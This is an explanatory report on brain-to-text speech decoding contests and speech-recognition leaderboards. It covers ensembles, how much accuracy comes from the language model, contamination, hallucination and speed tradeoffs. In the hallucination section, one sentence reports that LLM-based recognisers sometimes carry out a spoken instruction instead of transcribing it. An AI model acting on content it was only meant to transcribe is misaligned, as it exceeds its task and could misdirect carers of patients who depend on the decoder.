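The winners would still have finished first with one decoder and no merging, because their 8.09% error rate would have beaten TeamCyber's 8.26%. They could not have known in advance, though, how close the others would come.

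### What Feghhi and colleagues objected to

A year after the deadline, Feghhi and colleagues raised three objections to these results. They were not neutral, since they were proposing a smaller decoder of their own, a compact Transformer, but most of what they point to is easy to confirm from the entrants' descriptions.

One objection is that the text arrives late. The baseline and all four leading entries used bidirectional GRUs, which have to wait for the end of the sentence, and any merging of several decoders' outputs starts only after that. At 62 words per minute, the speed of participant T12's decoder in the original 2023 study, a ten-word sentence takes about ten seconds. This is a fair complaint about the benchmark but a weaker one about the entrants, since the organisers' baseline also had to wait for the end of the sentence.

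Their complaint about size does apply to the entrants. Up to ten GRUs and GPT-3.5 are hard to run on a modest device and harder to keep up to date. A decoder that adapts to drift has to adjust its network during use, so one with ten networks has ten times as much to adjust.

The test sentences came from Switchboard, a public collection of telephone conversations. The language models' training data may have included these conversations, which would make the systems that rely most on those models seem more accurate than they are.

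Feghhi and colleagues conclude that optimising for one metric "can lead to sacrifices along other dimensions important for real-world use". "Sacrifices" is too strong a word for the delay and the 320 GB, which the entrants inherited, but it fits the ensembles well enough. Before the merging stage, these systems could run with one encoder and openly available language models, and three of the four teams gave up at least part of that for a lower WER.

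### Why the organisers wanted accuracy

Willett and colleagues had good reasons for their metric. They write that speech decoders still routinely made errors, and that errors do the most harm on words that carry a sentence's meaning. They expected more accurate algorithms to make the technology more likely to reach patients.

If errors fell on words independently, lowering the word error rate from 9.76% to 5.77% would raise the share of ten-word sentences without mistakes from roughly 36% to 55%. A user would then have to correct about one sentence in two instead of two in three, a large practical difference. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true shares of error-free sentences are probably higher.

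The best evidence that accuracy matters comes from outside the contest. Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *Data for: An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, describe a 45-year-old man with ALS whose decoder got 97.5% of words right over the 8.4 months after his surgery. He used it for more than 248 hours of conversation, at about 32 words per minute. The study's code uses the same kind of n-gram and OPT stages as the benchmark's baseline. Heavy memory use did not prevent him from talking to his family, although he had a research team to maintain the equipment.

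The organisers also hoped to improve accuracy in future, with 100,000 training sentences instead of the benchmark's roughly 10,000, stronger language models, and single networks that would learn the whole task at once. They did not propose scoring memory use or delay.

### The 2025 contest

The next contest, Brain-to-Text '25, ran on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Endemann (2025), in *Brain-to-Text '25*, introduced it to prospective entrants by describing the 2024 results, including the success of using fine-tuned language models to merge the outputs of ensembles.

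The data came from the man in Card and colleagues' study, who had 256 electrodes, and covered 45 sessions over 20 months. The prompts were more varied than before, and included Switchboard, web text, lists built from frequent words, and random word sequences, where a language model has little context. Entrants had to decode 1,450 hidden sentences, split into a public part, used for scores during the contest, and a private part. The metric was again WER.

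The new baseline, which had a causal encoder, had a word error rate of 6.67% on the public part and 7.00% on the private part, and it needed 317.8 GB of memory. In their instructions, Card and colleagues told entrants to expect about 300 GB for the 5-gram model and at least 12.4 GB on the graphics card for OPT.

Zhang and colleagues, who led the public leaderboard in November 2025 with a system called BIT, list these scores:

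| Entry | How it produced its sentences | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | one causal network | 6.67% |
| Noise-based ensemble | one causal network, run repeatedly with added noise, then merged | 4.42% |
| BIT, single | one network pretrained on human and monkey recordings | 4.06% |
| Causal ensemble | several causal networks, merged | 3.09% |
| BIT, merged | 29 networks, merged by a fine-tuned GPT-4 | 1.76% |

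BIT cut the baseline's error rate by 4.91 percentage points. Of these, 2.61 came from the better encoder and 2.30, or 47% of the gain, from merging the networks' outputs, a split close to that of the 2024 winner. The number of networks had nearly tripled, from 10 to 29. Running all 29 in turn, at 0.24 seconds each, would take about seven seconds per sentence.

On the older '24 benchmark, the same team's single decoder reached an error rate of 6.35%, and using GPT-3.5 to merge the outputs of ten such decoders lowered it to 5.10%. Merging's share of the total improvement varies, and here it was only 27% because a better encoder contributed more.

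The best entrants had reached a WER of around 1.5% by the end of the '25 contest, according to *Efficient end-to-end brain-to-text decoding via neural pretraining* (Roth, 2026), a thesis by one of the participants. As far as Roth could tell, the top entries with published methods all passed their results through several models in succession, which takes much more computing than running one small model. Single systems have improved since then. In November 2026, *MAS-BIT* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) reported a WER of 6.93% on the '24 test and 3.89% on the private part of '25, without merging separately trained decoders or using an outside language model for rescoring. The first figure is still more than a percentage point higher than the 2024 winner's, and the second is more than twice that of the best '25 entrants.

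The materials for the '25 contest reflected the wider criteria that Feghhi and colleagues wanted, with a causal baseline and more varied prompts, but the scoring did not. WER still decided the order, and a system that relied on GPT-4 could lead. The organisers had little chance to respond to the critique, which appeared in July 2025, because the contest was open by September at the latest.

The baseline was causal, but the benchmark did not score causality, so the baseline's example had little influence. Some entrants did keep a causal encoder, including the team that reached a 3.09% error rate. Zhang and colleagues switched to a bidirectional encoder to get the most accuracy. They acknowledge that this makes it unsuitable for decoding speech as it happens, and that a causal version was feasible but would have been less accurate. Roth instead set out to build a small system that needed no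 outside language model. Its best version got 10.33% of words wrong, which was the lowest error rate for a single end-to-end network at the time but higher than that of the baseline every entrant could download.

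## How much of the accuracy comes from the language model?

The word error rate (WER) counts a word as correct whether the encoder read it from the brain signal or a language model filled it in from context. The score therefore does not show whether an entrant moved up the ranking by decoding brain activity better or by predicting English better. The difference matters because the language models use most of the baseline decoder's memory, and because a system that relies on them may fail when its user says something unusual. Several experiments show roughly how much the encoder and the language model each contribute, though their contributions can't be reduced to a single percentage because the two together are far more accurate than either alone.

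### How the language model overrules the encoder

The baseline decoder scores each candidate sentence *h* with three log-probabilities: one from the encoder, one from the 5-gram table and one from the language model OPT. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt this pipeline for their MAS-BIT study, they combined the three like this, and the candidate with the highest total won:

$$s(h) = 0.325\, s_{\text{encoder}}(h) + 0.45\, s_{\text{5-gram}}(h) + 0.55\, s_{\text{OPT}}(h)$$

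The two language-model weights add up to 1, about three times the encoder's weight. An encoder trained with CTC treats its time steps as independent, which tends to make its log-probabilities too extreme, and a small weight partly corrects for this. The weights therefore don't measure how much of the accuracy comes from the language models.

Suppose a user tries to say "could you bring my glasses" and the encoder mistakes the G for a K. Another user, a translator, wants her glosses, the notes she has written on a text, and the encoder reads the word correctly. With invented log-probabilities, the totals come out like this:

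| Intended word | Candidate | Encoder | 5-gram | OPT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| glasses | classes | −4 | −16 | −15 | −16.75 |
| glasses | glasses | −6 | −14 | −12 | −14.85 |
| glosses | glosses | −3 | −19 | −17 | −18.88 |
| glosses | glasses | −7 | −14 | −12 | −15.18 |

For the first user, the encoder favours "classes" by a factor of about seven, and the language models correct the error. For the translator, the encoder favours the correct word, "glosses", by a factor of about 55, but the system still outputs "glasses" because the language models favour the more common word. The encoder would have to favour "glosses" by a factor of nearly five million to outweigh them.

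In *Word-Level Error Analysis in Decoding Systems*, Huang, Patel and colleagues (2025) sorted the errors of speech recognisers and brain-to-text systems by word frequency. All the models did markedly worse on rare words, and mistakes on those words changed the meaning more. The language model is probably not the only cause, since rare words are also scarce in the recordings used to train the encoder.

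### What the encoder does without help

The phoneme error rate (PER) gives a rough estimate of how many words would be correct without a language model. The review *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports that in the first study of participant T12, the encoder got 19.7% of phonemes wrong and the full system got 23.8% of words wrong. If phoneme errors were independent, the encoder would get every phoneme right in only 52% of three-phoneme words. On that assumption, the language model cut the share of wrong words by about half. In practice errors cluster, so the encoder alone would probably get fewer words wrong than this, and the language model's contribution would be somewhat smaller.

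Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, trained a network on the Brain-to-Text '25 recordings to output letters directly, without a language model. It got 23.80% of characters wrong on validation sentences, which are set aside for checking a system during development. If errors were independent, a five-letter word would be right about a quarter of the time. Most of the errors came from misplacing the spaces between words, which a decoder with a vocabulary could often repair.

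Their result probably understates what the signal can provide, because the electrodes pick up activity related to speech movements, and English spelling is a poor guide to those movements. The encoder of BIT, a 2025 entry, got only 7.12% of phonemes wrong on the same man's validation sentences.

### The gap between the two versions of BIT

Zhang and colleagues built BIT in two versions around the same pretrained encoder. The cascade passes phoneme probabilities to the usual 5-gram and OPT stages. The end-to-end version feeds the encoder's internal features to a language model that writes the sentence itself. These are the single-system scores, before any merging:

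| Test | Cascade WER | End-to-end WER | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-to-Text '24 | 6.35% | 15.67% | 9.32 points |
| Brain-to-Text '25 (public) | 4.06% | 11.06% | 7.00 points |

Both versions use a language model, so the gap between them does not measure how much of the accuracy comes from having one. The end-to-end version uses Aero1-Audio, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on text and recorded speech. The versions also differ in several respects besides how they use the language model. The cascade searches for the best sentence and rescores up to 100 candidates, while the end-to-end version writes one sentence by sampling at random from the most likely next words. Zhang and colleagues chose random sampling for speed and acknowledge that a better method could lower the error rate.

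The end-to-end model also has the harder task of learning what neural features mean from fewer than 10,000 training sentences, whereas a 5-gram table needs only phoneme probabilities and a pronunciation dictionary. In BIT's tests, larger language models generally did worse than smaller ones, which suggests that a lack of knowledge about English was not what held the end-to-end version back.

The gap has since nearly closed. MAS-BIT, also built on a pretrained language model, came within 0.6 points of BIT's cascade on '24 and beat it on the public part of '25, with 3.61%. Most of the original gap therefore seems to have come from how well the 2025 design used its language model and its limited data.

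A cleaner comparison keeps the encoder fixed and changes only the language-model stage, as Feghhi and colleagues did in the LightBeam study with the organisers' baseline encoder. Their decoder normally applies a language model about once a second during the beam search. Applying it only once, at the end of the sentence, raised WER from 14.17% to 17.17% on '24 validation sentences and from 6.36% to 8.31% on '25. These differences come entirely from the language-model stage, but they don't measure its total contribution, because both versions use a language model.

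### Fewer phoneme errors don't always mean fewer word errors

Willett and colleagues have routinely seen improvements in phoneme error rate (PER) that did not show up in word error rate (WER), and the Linderman Lab and TeamCyber saw the same in the 2024 contest. The contributions of the encoder and the language model therefore don't simply add.

One likely reason is that PER depends only on the encoder's first choice for each sound, while the beam search uses all the probabilities. Suppose an encoder wrongly puts K at 50% and G at 45%. With the weights above, the language models can easily turn "classes" back into "glasses". If another encoder puts K at 99.9% and G at 0.01%, the language models' scores in the invented example don't favor "glasses" enough to reverse the mistake. Both encoders have made one phoneme error. An encoder that makes fewer errors but gives its wrong choices very high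 probabilities can therefore lose more words. The search settings also matter. Feghhi and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had tuned the baseline decoder's settings to its own encoder, which puts any new encoder at a disadvantage.

BIT is a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues found that encoders with lower PERs consistently produced lower WERs, in both the cascade and the end-to-end version. These are the figures for '24, with PER on validation sentences and WER on the hidden test:

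| Encoder | PER | End-to-end WER |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline type of network | 18.67% | 19.9% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 17.26% | 16.5% |
| Pretrained on human recordings | 15.95% | 15.8% |
| Pretrained on human and monkey recordings | 14.39% | 15.67% |

The encoders rank in the same order in both columns, but similar drops in phoneme error can come with very different drops in word error. Going from the first encoder to the second cut phoneme error by 1.4 points and word error by 3.4. Going from the third to the fourth cut phoneme error by slightly more, but word error by only about 0.1 points. A lower PER is therefore a fair sign that an encoder has improved, but it is a poor measure of how much its user will notice.

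### Replacing the brain signal with noise

A direct way to test whether a decoder uses brain activity is to feed it noise instead. Most of these tests have been done on non-invasive decoders, which use recordings made outside the skull with electrodes on the scalp (EEG) or sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields (MEG). These signals are much weaker than those from implanted electrodes, so the decoders rely more on a language model.

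*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examines a design in which a network passes EEG features for each word to BART, a pretrained language model that writes the sentence. The recordings came from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. Jo and colleagues trained one copy of the system on EEG and another on random numbers, then tested each copy on both.

| Trained on | Tested on | WER | WER with teacher forcing |
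|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 108.43% | 78.08% |
| EEG | Noise | 108.31% | 78.07% |
| Noise | EEG | 110.96% | 78.09% |
| Noise | Noise | 110.98% | 78.09% |

Teacher forcing gives the model the correct previous words at each step, so it only has to predict the next one. It is a normal training technique, but the original study of this design also used it in testing. Using it in testing lowered WER by 30 points or more, whether or not the system had any EEG. Without it, the models' output often began with "He was", whatever the person had been reading. Given the EEG for a lukewarm film review, the system produced text about a man elected to the US House of Representatives in 1946. Two other language models, Pegasus and T5, gave similar results.

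The problem persisted after the critique. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that several representative systems could not produce meaningful text without teacher forcing. Jo and colleagues recommended using a noise baseline and testing without teacher forcing, as does *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025). Non-invasive decoding has since made some progress. In *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones reported the first non-invasive result to clearly beat chance on standard measures, partly by adding a large language model for rescoring.

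Testing a decoder on noise can also reveal shortcuts that have nothing to do with language models. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) re-examined an influential MEG decoder for speech that people listen to. The decoder uses three seconds of recording from the start of each word and predicts all the words in a sentence together. Tested on the fifty most common words, it was right 22.3% of the time, compared with 9.5% when it handled each word separately. When it predicted words together from synthetic signals with no brain activity, it was right 22.0% of the time. The three-second recordings overlap, and the amount of overlap reveals how long each word lasted, which helps the decoder identify short words like "the".

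Jayalath and Parker Jones then decoded each word separately, which removes the clue, and combined the results with Qwen3-8B, an open language model. They tested this on 100 short sentences that a patient might need, with a vocabulary of 92 words and five recordings for each word.

| Input | WER |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73.8% |
| MEG alone | 74.3% |
| MEG and language model | 36.6% |
| Shuffled MEG and language model | 88.3% |
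| Noise and language model | 97.1% |

Adding the language model to the MEG decoder reduced error by 37.7 points, and adding MEG to the language model reduced it by 37.2. Whichever component was added last would get nearly all the credit, so it makes little sense to assign either a fixed share. Shuffled recordings and noise gave worse results than the language model alone because they led the search towards the wrong words.

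The result also depended on the language model's weight and prompt. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 cut WER from 74.3% to 36.6%, but raising it to 2 increased WER to 59.7%, because the language model's predictions increasingly outweighed the recording. Replacing a generic prompt with one describing the patient-care setting cut WER by 18.6 points, from 55.2% to 36.6%.

These conditions were favourable because the decoder knew when each word started and how many words each sentence had, and because the person had heard the words instead of trying to say them. Generative AI also helped to write the test sentences, which may make them easier for a language model to predict than a patient's own sentences.

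For implanted electrodes, researchers calculate PER before the language model runs, so PER already rules out the worst case, in which all the accuracy comes from the language model. MAS-BIT's last stage writes the final sentence from neural features and two draft transcripts. Zhang and colleagues tested this stage by keeping the drafts but swapping in neural features from another sentence by the same person. WER rose from 9.4% to 106.7% on '24 validation sentences and from 4.5% to 107.7% on '25. It would have risen much less if the system were mostly guessing plausible English. The test shows that the output depends on the recording, but it doesn't measure how many of the encoder's mistakes the language model corrects.

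### Test sentences in the training text

Language models may have been trained on the Switchboard sentences used in the '24 test. Outsiders can't check this for the winning entry, which used GPT-3.5, because OpenAI has not published that model's training text.

Researchers can check some other combinations of training text and test. Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, searched the Pile, a large public collection of training text, for sentences from two speech recognition tests. LibriSpeech consists of audiobooks from Project Gutenberg, and 6,873 of its 11,126 evaluation sentences (62%) were in books that the Pile contains. They also found 10,388 of the 32,796 evaluation sentences (32%) from the English part of Common Voice, in which volunteers read sentences aloud. The Common Voice figure may be too low because the search missed sentences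 with slightly different wording.

Overlap does not prove that scores are inflated. The leaked LibriSpeech sentences were slightly more predictable than the others for language models trained on the Pile, but also for simple n-gram models trained on neither group, so they were easier to predict even without leakage. To isolate the effect of leakage, Tseng and colleagues trained pairs of language models from scratch, adding 82 books with LibriSpeech sentences to the training text of one model in each pair. The contaminated models consistently gave the leaked sentences higher probabilities, and more training data did not weaken the effect.

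They then built speech recognisers around the largest pair, with 6.9 billion parameters. On LibriSpeech's easier test set, WER on leaked sentences was lower with the contaminated model, at 3.50% compared with 3.94%. But WER also fell from 3.96% to 3.61% on sentences that neither model had seen, so less than 0.1 points of the improvement was specific to the leak. On the harder set, WER on leaked sentences rose slightly, from 6.85% to 6.97%. Contamination changed the recognisers' probabilities much more clearly than their word errors.

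That is reassuring for speech recognition, where clear audio is usually enough to identify the word, but less so for brain-to-text, where the signal is weaker and the choice of word depends more often on the language model. Fine-tuning the language model on the participants' sentences helps there. When Feghhi and colleagues skipped this step for LightBeam, WER on '24 validation sentences rose from 14.17% to 15.89%. Adapting a decoder to its user is legitimate, but LightBeam's fine-tuning text combined training and validation sentences. Unless the team held out the validation sentences for this comparison, some of the 1.7-point difference may come from fine-tuning on the same sentences used to measure it.

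### Fluent errors and invented text

WER treats ten words of gibberish and a well-formed sentence about the wrong subject alike, although a listener will probably query only the gibberish.

Speech recognisers built on large language models sometimes invent whole passages. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) counted fluent text with no basis in the audio. Such text was rare on VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings, but appeared in up to 20% of outputs on CallHome, a noisier set of telephone calls. The researchers labelled most outputs automatically, using thresholds calibrated on a small hand-checked sample, so the exact rate depends on those thresholds.

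Much of the earlier work on detecting and preventing invented text used non-speech audio or artificially damaged speech, so it was unclear how often models invented text in ordinary recordings. *HALAS* (2026), a collection of human-annotated errors on unprocessed real speech, found that a substantial amount of the invented text was severe, whichever model produced it. Existing detection methods detected it poorly.

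The hallucinations covered in *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) include cases where the system translates speech instead of transcribing it, repeats a phrase repeatedly, or carries out a spoken instruction instead of writing it down. Carrying out instructions could be an especially serious problem for people who rely on a decoder to instruct a carer.

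Disrupting how a speech recogniser processes audio is not enough to make it invent fluent text. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) bypassed the final encoder block in two recognisers, neither built around a large language model. Nearly every transcript changed, but none of the 354 outputs they judged was a fluent fabrication. The recognisers instead produced garbled or repetitive text, which is easy to spot. This fits the idea that the fluency comes from a strong language model, although the experiment did not test that directly.

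Brain-to-text systems can have the same weakness, as LISA did before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on one participant's prompted sentences may help less when recordings are noisy or remarks are unusual.

### Depending on another company's model

The 2024 winner and BIT's merged entries relied on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for the final sentence. In daily use, the merging would happen before the user had seen any text, so OpenAI's servers would receive several versions of everything the user tried to say, including remarks the user might have deleted after reading them. Using a server would also add a delay after the end of each sentence, when the other person is already waiting, and the delay would vary with the connection. If the connection failed, a well-designed system could fall back on a single decoder, though it would make more errors.

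Using a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 also carries a longer-term risk, because the model exists only on OpenAI's servers. If OpenAI withdrew it, someone would have to fine-tune a replacement and test it again with the patient's data, and the new model might make different mistakes. An update to the model could also change the output even if the decoder stayed the same. This would be a nuisance for a research team, but a patient could be left with a less reliable device and no way to restore the old version.

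A hosted model no longer looks necessary for a low WER, which was the obvious reason to accept its risks. Feghhi and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that can run on local hardware, to merge the outputs of ten decoders and reached an average WER of 5.01% on the '24 test. BIT had scored 5.10% with GPT-3.5. The two systems also used different encoders and search methods, so this is not a direct comparison of the language models.

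### Does it matter where a correct word comes from?

People also use context to recognise speech, and we don't consider this cheating. They can usually identify a word even when a cough obscures the middle of it. A paralysed person who wants their glasses benefits just as much from the right word whether the encoder or the 5-gram table supplied it. Language models have helped in simpler devices for years. The survey *Bayesian Networks for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) describes how letter prediction makes brain-controlled typing faster and more accurate. Improving an encoder requires recordings from people with implants, which are scarce, but a better language model can help every user of a compatible decoder without new recordings.

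This is a convincing answer to the objection that accuracy from a language model is not real accuracy. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech decoding, finds that the strongest results generally combine neural encoders with language models. The argument is weaker when the system gets a word wrong. A human listener who is unsure can ask, but a typical decoder prints its best guess without indicating that the language model overrode the signal. The problem is worst for people whose speech is least like the training text because of unusual names, technical vocabulary or dialect.

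A decoder could let its user reduce the language model's influence before saying something unusual. In the invented example, cutting both language-model weights to a quarter of their original values would be just enough for the translator to get "glosses". But at the same setting, the person who wanted "glasses" would get "classes".

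## What do lower error rates cost in speech recognition?

The tradeoff between accuracy and speed is easier to measure in speech recognition than in brain decoding, because the main public leaderboard for speech recognition times its open systems on the same type of machine. In March 2026, the most accurate open system made 0.63 fewer errors per hundred words than the best of the very fast ones, but ran at less than a sixth of the speed. That is a real drawback, though a much smaller one than having to run ten decoders and send their output to GPT-3.5. The most accurate system was also faster than most of those ranked just below it, so higher accuracy did not always mean lower speed.

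### The Open ASR Leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, launched the leaderboard in September 2023. By 27 March 2026 it covered 86 systems, 74 of them open, and 12 datasets. The main track uses English recordings of up to 30 seconds from eight test sets, which include audiobooks, meetings, TED talks and European Parliament speeches. A system's overall score is the unweighted average of its eight word error rates (WERs), so three hours of TED talks count as much as 100 hours of financial meetings. Before scoring, the software removes punctuation, capitals and fillers such as "um" so that differences in transcription style don't count as errors.

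Srivastav and colleagues measured each open system's speed on an 80 GB NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor. When a system needed too much memory to process the standard batch of 64 recordings, they cut the batch to 48, 32 or fewer, which usually lowers RTFx. The speed figures therefore partly reflect how much memory each system needs. They would differ on other hardware, but they are comparable with one another.

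The leaderboard ranks systems by average WER, lowest first, though visitors can re-sort it by speed (RTFx). Speed is shown but doesn't affect the default ranking, much like processing time under DARPA's 1988 rules.

### Why some decoders are so much faster

Many of the leading systems have similar encoders based on the Conformer, which combines a mechanism for relating distant parts of a recording with one for picking up local patterns. They differ more in their decoders, which turn the encoder's output into text.

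CTC decoding is very simple because the decoder can pick the best symbol at each time step independently. This suits a graphics processor, which can process all the steps in parallel.

A transducer adds a small network that tracks the text so far, so each new symbol can depend on earlier ones. It moves along the recording and at each point either writes a symbol or moves on. The token-and-duration transducer (TDT) also predicts how many time steps to skip, so it can jump over a pause or a long vowel. Its steps must run in order, but each takes little computation.

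The third design is a Transformer decoder that writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It gives a transcript *y* of the audio *X* this probability:

$$P(y \mid X) = \prod_{i} P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, X)$$

An autoregressive decoder predicts each token from the ones before it, so a 40-token sentence takes 40 sequential passes. A large language model used as a decoder works the same way but has been pretrained on a great deal of text. It is often larger too, which makes each pass slower.

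*PazaBench* (2026), a separate benchmark of African languages, found the same ordering by speed. The median RTFx was 451 for 16 encoder-only models, 116 for 23 encoder-decoder models and 17 for 13 models built on large language models. The median WER in all three groups was around 100%, partly because 19 of the 52 models had been trained only on English. The benchmark is therefore little help in deciding which design is most accurate.

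### The price of a tenth of a point

These are some of the open systems from the March 2026 ranking, with NVIDIA's Canary, Parakeet and FastConformer models alongside others from Cohere, IBM and OpenAI:

| System | Decoder | WER | RTFx | On the Pareto frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | Transformer | 5.42% | 525 | Yes |
| Granite Speech 4.0 1B | Large language model | 5.52% | 280 | No |
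| Canary Qwen 2.5B | Large language model | 5.63% | 418 | No |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | TDT | 6.05% | 3,390 | Yes |
| Parakeet TDT v3 | TDT | 6.32% | 3,330 | No |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | CTC | 7.40% | 2,730 | No |
| Whisper Large v3 | Transformer | 7.44% | 146 | No |
| FastConformer CTC Large | CTC | 8.96% | 6,400 | Yes |

Srivastav and colleagues' condensed table has 19 open systems, and for these two criteria only the three marked here are on the frontier. Some other system beats each of the remaining 16 on both accuracy and speed. Moving along the frontier gets expensive quickly:

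| Move | WER reduction | Slowdown | Extra processing per tenth of a point, for 1,000 hours of audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastConformer CTC Large to Parakeet TDT v2 | 2.91 points | 1.9 times | 17 seconds |
| Parakeet TDT v2 to Cohere Transcribe | 0.63 points | 6.5 times | 15 minutes |

Cutting the error rate by a tenth of a point takes more than fifty times as much processing on the second move as on the first. Each tenth also reduces speed by about 2% on the first move and 26% on the second.

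Whether the extra processing time matters depends on the user. On one A100, Cohere Transcribe would transcribe 1,000 hours of audio in just under two hours, and Parakeet TDT v2 would take 18 minutes. At 150 words a minute, 1,000 hours is nine million words, so the extra 97 minutes would prevent about 57,000 errors. Almost anyone with an archive to transcribe would accept the longer wait. A company that transcribes millions of hours might not, and A100 speeds are little help to someone who needs a recogniser to run on a phone.

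Cohere Transcribe also shows that the most accurate system need not require the most computation. Its decoder writes one token at a time but is not a pretrained language model, yet the system was more accurate and faster than every system in the table that used one. Four months earlier, Srivastav and colleagues had listed Conformer encoders with large language model decoders as the most accurate combination. The ranking ignored speed, and one of the less computationally demanding designs still came first. Cohere Transcribe soon lost the lead. On 22 May, Codesota's *Speech-to-text* listed IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 2B, which does use a language model, in first place with 5.33%.

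Speed depends on more than the type of decoder. NVIDIA's Canary 1B has an ordinary Transformer decoder and an RTFx of 235, well below Canary Qwen's 418. The encoder also matters. Among systems that write one token at a time, those with Conformer encoders averaged an RTFx of 758, compared with 201 for those with the encoder from OpenAI's Whisper.

Some systems off the frontier have strengths that neither WER nor RTFx measures. Parakeet TDT v3 is slightly slower and less accurate in English than v2, but it handles 25 languages instead of one. Whisper Large v3 makes more errors than Parakeet v3 and runs at about a twentieth of the speed, but anyone dictating account numbers has a reason to use it. In *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (December 2026), Zhong and Bezzam compared the two on 300 workplace recordings full of file paths, phone numbers and other values that have to be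 exactly right. Both models had a WER of around 10% on these recordings, but Whisper preserved 87.31% of the 1,482 values and Parakeet only 78.81%, a difference of about 126 values.

### Can token-by-token decoding go faster?

Predicting several tokens at once can recover some speed. In *Towards Effective and Efficient Non-autoregressive decoders for Conformer and LLM-based ASR*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) built a decoder that works through the text block by block, predicting all the tokens in a block in parallel. Because it predicts each token independently of the others in its block, the tokens may not fit together. If the audio fits both "ice cream" and "I scream", the decoder can output "I cream". To guard against this, the search combines the block decoder's scores with those of a CTC decoder and an ordinary token-by-token decoder.

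With Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, as the decoder, this made transcription of the LibriSpeech audiobooks up to 2.31 times as fast with no statistically significant rise in WER. Two versions without a language model ran up to 1.44 and 1.55 times as fast. Wang and colleagues could also use the time saved to improve accuracy. At about the same real-time factor as before, the language-model version cut WER by 0.13 points, or 3.8%, which implies a starting WER of about 3.4%. The method also worked on much harder recordings of elderly people in dementia assessments, which the same version transcribed up to 1.61 times as fast.

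Parakeet TDT v2 is about eight times as fast as Canary Qwen. A 2.31-fold speedup would help Canary Qwen, but Parakeet would still be about three and a half times as fast.

### Long recordings

The leaderboard has a separate track for English recordings of more than 30 seconds, taken from earnings calls, TED talks and interviews. The ranking there looks rather different:

| System | WER, short | WER, long | RTFx, short | RTFx, long |
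|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42% | 9.73% | 525 | 418 |
| Parakeet TDT v3 | 6.32% | 10.7% | 3,330 | 1,000 |
| Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63% | 11.2% | 418 | 16.1 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 7.44% | 11.2% | 146 | 68.6 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 7.40% | 12.9% | 2,730 | 2,790 |

The long recordings come from a different mix of sources than the short clips, so the rise in WER isn't due to length alone, but comparing systems within each set is still useful. On short clips, Canary Qwen is 0.69 points more accurate than Parakeet TDT v3 and runs at an eighth of the speed. On long recordings, it is half a point less accurate and 62 times slower. A user who chose Canary Qwen from the main ranking to transcribe meetings would therefore get a much slower system with no gain in accuracy.

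It is not clear why Canary Qwen slows down so much. Srivastav and colleagues mention that systems differ in how much audio they can take in at once and how they split longer recordings. Long inputs also take more memory, which probably forces smaller batches. Generating one token at a time can't be the whole explanation, since Cohere Transcribe does that too and loses only a fifth of its speed.

How much accuracy a faster system gives up also depends heavily on the test recordings. In November 2025, Parakeet CTC 1.1B had a long-form WER of 6.68%, a quarter of a point higher than the 6.43% of the much slower Whisper Large v3. By March 2026 the gap was 1.7 points, although neither system's RTFx had changed. The leaderboard had grown from 11 datasets to 12 in between, and the most likely reason for the wider gap is that the average now included harder recordings.

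Commercial services take the top four places on the long track. ElevenLabs Scribe v2 leads with an error rate of 7.32%, 2.4 points ahead of Cohere Transcribe, the best open system. None of these services has a speed figure, because they run on their owners' hardware and timing them from outside would include network and queue delays. Scribe v2 may be a very large model or a fairly small one, so nobody outside ElevenLabs can place it on the frontier between speed and accuracy. Customers see only its price and its transcripts, and they have to send their audio to the company to use it.

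### Are the top systems really different?

In March 2026, the leaderboard's first-place system was 0.05 points ahead of the second and 0.63 ahead of the tenth. Oh (2026), in *Position*, a critique of the phrase "state of the art", tested whether such gaps are statistically significant. Oh compared all 190 pairs of the top 20 systems from October 2025, when the leader was 0.11 points ahead, across the eight test sets. Only 17 pairs (9%) differed significantly at the usual 5% level on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

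Oh also applied three more lenient checks. With eight test sets, they come down to these:

- The system with the better average should win on at least five of the eight.
- It should keep its lead if any one test set is dropped.
- Its average lead should be more than a fifth of the standard deviation of its leads on the individual sets.

In 87 pairs, or 46%, the higher-ranked system failed at least one. For example, a system that is 2 points better on recorded meetings and 0.1 points worse on each of the other seven sets still leads by 0.16 points on average.

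These results don't show that the systems are equally good. Eight test sets give the Wilcoxon test little data, and a system that wins on seven can still fall short of significance at the 5% level if its one loss is large. Oh's tests bear mostly on whether a lead would carry over to other kinds of recording. It is easier to tell whether one system is better on these particular recordings, because they contain about 170 hours of speech, or some 1.5 million words. If errors were independent, chance would typically shift the difference between two systems' averages by only about 0.05 points. By that estimate, the gap between first and tenth place is real for these recordings, but the gap between first and second could be noise.

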